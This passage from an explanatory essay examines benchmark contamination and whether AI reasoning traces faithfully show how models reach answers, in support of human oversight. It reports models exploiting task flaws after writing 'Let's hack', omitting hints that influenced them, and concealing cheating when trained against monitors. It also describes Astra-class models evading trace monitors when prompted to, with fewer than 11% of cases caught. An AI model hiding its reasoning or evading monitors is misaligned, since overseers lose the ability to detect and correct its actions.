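A more serious objection is that some of the details may not have been irrelevant. Apple did not release its NoOp questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added details to 945 questions, and the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the details irrelevant. One rejected detail was that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. On the remaining 117 questions, scores fell by two points at most, and no drop was distinguishable from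 zero, even for GPT-4o. The post concludes that the models had reasonably treated the details as if they were mentioned for a reason.

This probably explains much of the original result for GPT-4o, but the check may have made the test easier, because a model asked to remove ambiguous details may remove the ones that mislead models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions and a second model kept 36%. The two often disagreed, although the drops disappeared in both cases. Some of Apple's published examples also show models making clear mistakes. For example, when asked what school supplies cost now, o1-preview took 10% off because prices had been lower last year. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why Llama3-8B did no better when given eight worked examples that all contained irrelevant details and solved the problems without using them. The models of 2024 were fragile, though perhaps less so than Apple's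 figures suggest.

### Two maths exams

In the puzzle study, Shojaee and colleagues give different evidence of contamination, from the AIME, a yearly American maths contest for strong school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but models did worse on it. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, so they were more likely to be in the training data.

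The researchers treat this only as a possible sign. They also found that reasoning models had a larger lead over ordinary models on the 2025 exam. This may be because ordinary models could no longer rely on memorised answers, or because the problems required more reasoning. Chance could also play a part, since each year's two papers have only 30 questions in total, and three questions change a score by ten points. Different people sat the exam each year, and problems that are easier for people may not be easier for models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found no clear evidence of contamination in leading models' scores on the 2025 exam, but that result does not rule out contamination in scores on the 2024 exam, where it is suspected.

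### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which appeared in November 2026, provides more direct evidence. Researchers gave four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, a few solved examples and a test question. They then let each model keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, and one reproduced a typing error. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 80.1% of the GSM8K test and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 0.8%.

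When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved a leaked question without having seen it. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions weren't marked as leaked, and it got about 86% of those right, only five points below its original score. The real inflation could be larger, since a model that has seen most of a test has probably seen the rest, even if it doesn't recite it. Even so, most of a test can leak without the leak accounting for most of a model's score.

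### Questions that no model has seen

Testing models on newly generated questions reduces contamination. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, generate problems on demand, with more than 10^15 possible versions of each task, and exclude any whose solution would not fit in a model's token budget. They tested 101 models. On the hardest tasks, which include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%. Such scores show that these problems were hard for 2025 models, but not how much older benchmarks had overstated the models' abilities.

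Srivastava and colleagues do not count learning a general method from similar problems as contamination. Fodor is stricter and also treats learning the form of the questions as a kind of contamination. Which view is right depends on what the score is supposed to predict. A model that has practised every type of school question can do school maths, but its score is a poor guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

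Two studies compared models on material from before and after their training data ended. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on forecasting questions whose outcomes they could have read about in training. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well 18 models understand online discussions, found no systematic advantage on threads from 2008 to 2018 over threads from early 2026. The difference makes sense because a report of an event's outcome answers a forecasting question about it, but the text of a discussion doesn't supply the answers to questions written about it later.

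In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and built each into a family of four related prompts, 544 in all. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Memorised answers cannot explain the high single-try scores, because the questions were new. The lower figure shows that the kind of fragility Apple studied persists in the best models, though 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which GSM-Symbolic did not test.

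Open problems in mathematics are the strongest check on memorisation, since nobody has an answer that could be in the training data. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues cite a formalisation of the generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also cite formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Fodor's objection that maths benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can score well with bad reasoning, does not apply to a machine-checked proof. In 2024 the Apple team hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and only imitate steps from their training data. That is hard to defend for today's models unless "imitate" also covers combining known steps into a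 new proof, as mathematicians do.

Failed attempts usually go unreported, so famous AI proofs show what AI can do at its best but don't show how often it succeeds. A fixed set of problems does give a success rate. On the second batch of First Proof, the best model got six or seven of the ten research-level questions right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

### What inflated scores do to a forecast

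How much contamination matters for a forecast depends on whether it is growing. If it inflates benchmark scores by a constant amount, they are too high but rise at the same rate as scores on fresh questions would. If the inflation grows, benchmark scores rise too fast, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that contamination can make apparent progress diverge from actual progress in this way.

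Suppose models would score 50% on fresh questions and are improving by ten points a year, so they will reach 90% in four years. If contamination adds a constant five points, a forecaster sees 55% and predicts three and a half years. If the inflation also grows by two points a year, the forecaster sees scores rise by 12 points a year and predicts less than three years. For time horizons, constant inflation means overstating every horizon by the same factor. A factor of two makes the forecast one doubling time earlier, or about 135 days at the pace of 2025.

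To tell whether inflation is constant or growing, researchers would need several years of scores on a public test and a matching fresh one. No such series seems to exist for the leading models, but some studies provide partial evidence. In GSM-Symbolic, Phi-2, a small model, scored 11.6 points lower on new questions than on the original ones, while GPT-4o scored only 0.1 lower. GPT-4o led Phi-2 by 42 points on the original questions and by more than 53 on the new ones, so the public test understated the difference between them.

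Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score open models could reach with a given amount of training computation, then checked whether later models exceeded it. Growing contamination would push later models above the old limit. On four of six benchmarks, the limit barely moved between mid-2024 and March 2025, which is evidence against growing score inflation on those tests. On difficult maths, the limit kept rising, which could reflect better training, more contamination or both.

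The evidence from late 2026 is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two versions of the Chinese model Kimi on 63 computer tasks with hidden grading rules. While working, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules it had not been given on nine tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, K3. In another test, K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on familiar coding tasks and 68.0% on altered versions, though the alterations may also have made the tasks harder. Two models from one developer are not enough to establish a trend. Leakage of GSM8K ranged from 0.8% to 80.1% among four recent base models, so contamination is currently a bigger problem for comparing models from different developers.

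## Whether written reasoning shows how a model reaches its answer

Even on a clean test, a score records only whether the final answer is right. A model's reasoning trace might show more, such as a mistake in its working or the reason for an action, and safety researchers hope to oversee AI agents by reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes a monitor as an automated system that reads an agent's trace and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block or review the action. Models that exploit flaws in a task often write something like "Let's hack" first.

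A model's written reasoning, or trace, is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can still help the model, because every extra token lets the network do more computation before it answers. A trace that isn't fully faithful can also help an overseer, since a model that leaves out most of its working may still write that it plans to cheat. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer something of interest, such as cheating, from the trace, so it depends on the monitor as well as the model.

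### Right and wrong solutions in Claude's traces

In the puzzle study, Shojaee and colleagues extracted the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its traces and ran each through a simulator. For each solution, they recorded whether it was correct, which move failed if it wasn't, and how far through the trace it appeared. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and mostly found a correct one late. On puzzles beyond the point where its accuracy collapsed, it never wrote a correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

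This analysis describes what the traces contain but does not test whether they are faithful, because the researchers did not alter the traces to see whether the answers changed and had no access to Claude's internal states. They also instructed the model to write out the complete list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution, so the traces partly reflect the instructions. The results do rule out one explanation of the collapse, that Claude solved the hard puzzles in its trace and then copied the solution out wrongly.

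### Hints that models use but don't mention

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the hint only 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for the same model, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8%.

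*Lie to Me* suggests three reasons for the gap between its figure and Anthropic's: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and it counted more kinds of remark as a mention. The rate depends on the test as well as the model. But even at 74.8%, about a quarter of the influenced answers did not mention the hint. Reasoning models mention hints more often than ordinary ones do. Chua and Evans found a rate of only 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

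Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakenly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread across many units, so any prose account of it must leave things out. In Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, over half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more tokens. This is a good reason not to call every incomplete trace unfaithful, but an overseer still can't tell from a trace whether it omits an influence that matters.

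### Steps that don't affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual steps instead of whole traces. After each step they stopped the trace, asked for an answer immediately, and measured the probability of the answer that the model gives with its full trace. They then slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured the probability again. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is

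score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

A step counts as "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Parts of the trace do affect the answer, since Nemotron's accuracy mostly held when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were removed but fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were.

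The scores probably overstate how many steps are decorative. An early step in a long derivation can be essential but make no difference when the model has to answer immediately, because the solution is still several steps away. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average. The removal experiment is better evidence that many steps are unnecessary, although a model may be able to redo a missing calculation internally if the problem is easy enough.

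### Traces that help without meaning anything

Kambhampati's research group studied mazes, where a program can check every step of a trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Some models learned from correct traces, and others from swapped traces, each of which recorded the search of a different maze but was followed by the correct path for the maze the model had to solve.

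| Mazes | Traces in training | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like, with loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like, with loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |
| Cave-like, after reinforcement learning | Correct | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like, after reinforcement learning | Swapped | 98.5% | 0% |

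Irrelevant traces helped at least as much as correct ones. Models trained on a mixture of the two did worse than models trained on either alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help because they are consistent, regardless of what they mean. The reinforcement learning result may matter most for commercial models. Rewarding only the final path made the model trained on correct traces much more accurate, but that model then produced valid traces about half as often.

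The swapped traces show that a trace can help without containing any information about the problem. This may not be true of commercial models' traces, since these models learn from human writing and nobody deliberately trains them on reasoning for the wrong question. However, the group got largely similar results when it fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already learned from ordinary text.

The maze results also cast doubt on the Apple team's measure of "reasoning effort". Shojaee and colleagues measure it by the number of tokens in a trace, so they describe the shorter traces near the collapse as reduced effort. In one of the maze models, trace length followed difficulty almost perfectly on mazes like those in its training data (a rank correlation of 0.98) but had almost no relation to it on cave-like ones (0.02). A short trace on an unfamiliar problem may therefore be weak evidence of how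 much work the problem needs or how much the model has done.

An earlier experiment replaced the written reasoning with dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. It failed when it had to answer immediately, but got every answer right when a row of dots came first, because it could use the extra positions to compute intermediate sums. The model learned this only from examples that split the problem into sums it could do in parallel, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that much larger models now do benefit, carrying out several steps of reasoning over meaningless tokens. It also recovers the intermediate values from the models' internal states, so an auditor with access to those states can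 see some of what is missing from the text.

### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably work by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace is there to make a good answer more likely to come next, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. It does not narrate a chain of reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express the idea as a search for some text A that improves the model's chances on a task T:

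P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone).

This condition doesn't require A to make sense to people. Kambhampati and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its traces. When DeepSeek retrained the model on curated English traces to make its reasoning readable, its accuracy got worse.

OpenAI's Bubeck takes the opposite view, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Asked how an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, Bubeck said the company had released the chain of thought for anyone to read. The company had in fact released a summary, which two experts rewrote with help from another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces, so outsiders can't check whether Bubeck is right about the newest models.

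Raw traces alone would not settle the disagreement, because a model that has learned from human writing will tend to produce text that looks like human reasoning whether or not the text reflects its computation. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to alter the traces or look inside the model, as Zhao and colleagues did with open models. They found that some steps strongly affected the answer and many others did not, which fits neither view neatly. Kambhampati's maze experiments refute the assumption that a trace must be meaningful to help, but they can't show how a much larger model solves a research problem.

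### Why hard tasks leave more in the text

The case for monitoring does not depend on traces being complete. Korbak and colleagues base their argument on how the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, works. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and it can send a result back to the first layer for more work only by writing it as a token. A long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the trace. Dots cannot replace written steps on such tasks, because they allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain.

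This argument shows that the trace must carry information, but people may still be unable to read it. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable by default because models learn to use language from human text. Kambhampati doubts that anyone can rely on this, and the R1-Zero example gives that doubt some support.

Experiments with harder hints support Korbak and colleagues. METR (2025) gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its trace to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the trace. Arav Dhoot tested 11 models from six families in a repeat of a similar experiment by Google DeepMind researchers. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required computation. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 39%, because a model can adopt a professor's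 answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it.

### What models can do without writing

The argument from necessity covers only tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, and there are now fewer of them. In June 2026, *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that answer with no written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, with an interval from under one minute to 62 minutes. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

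The estimate for Astra is rough because the tests were too easy for it. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer tests alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then assumed that Astra would fail ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Sixteen benchmarks gave a usable horizon individually, with a median of two or three minutes, but this leaves out the tasks that Astra has mastered. At 80% success, the overall horizon is under two minutes.

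The raw scores are easier to interpret. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 28% of the original ARC puzzles and Astra solved 92%. They scored 39% and 77% on competition maths, and 37% and 70% on the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi. Astra scored only 31% on sudoku. It can clearly do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor could, but nobody has a good measure of how much more.

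OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade its trace monitors when testers told them to. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed within ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that a monitor reading only the trace caught fewer than 11% of cases when testers prompted Astra to evade it. The outlet attributes Astra's less legible traces to "recurrent depth", a design that reuses layers to allow more steps of computation before the model writes a token. If that is right, the argument from a fixed number of layers is weaker for Astra than for the models of 2025. Korbak and colleagues had warned that new architectures could have this effect.

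### What overseers can use traces for

Training can also make traces less useful. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding only final results may let traces drift away from readable English, and that rewarding traces that look good may make them less faithful. According to *Learning to Be Monitored*, training a model against a monitor can encourage it to conceal cheating. The paper also develops training methods meant to make traces more informative, so the effect depends on what developers reward. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to watch for a decline, by having a language model grade traces for legibility and for how much of the reasoning they cover.

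A plan to cheat in a trace is a good reason to block an action or investigate it, even if the trace leaves out much of the reasoning. A harmless-looking trace is much weaker evidence that the action is safe. On an easy task it is almost no evidence, because the model could have done any harmful reasoning internally. It is stronger evidence when the task needs long reasoning, provided that developers have measured what the model can do without writing its reasoning out and have not trained its traces to look safe. Korbak and colleagues note that even then the trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

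Reasoning traces are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. They recommend checking the solution itself. Apple's researchers used simulators to do this for every solution in Claude's traces, which is a sound way to find a solution's first wrong move. To learn why the model wrote that move, they would have needed to intervene on the trace or examine the network.
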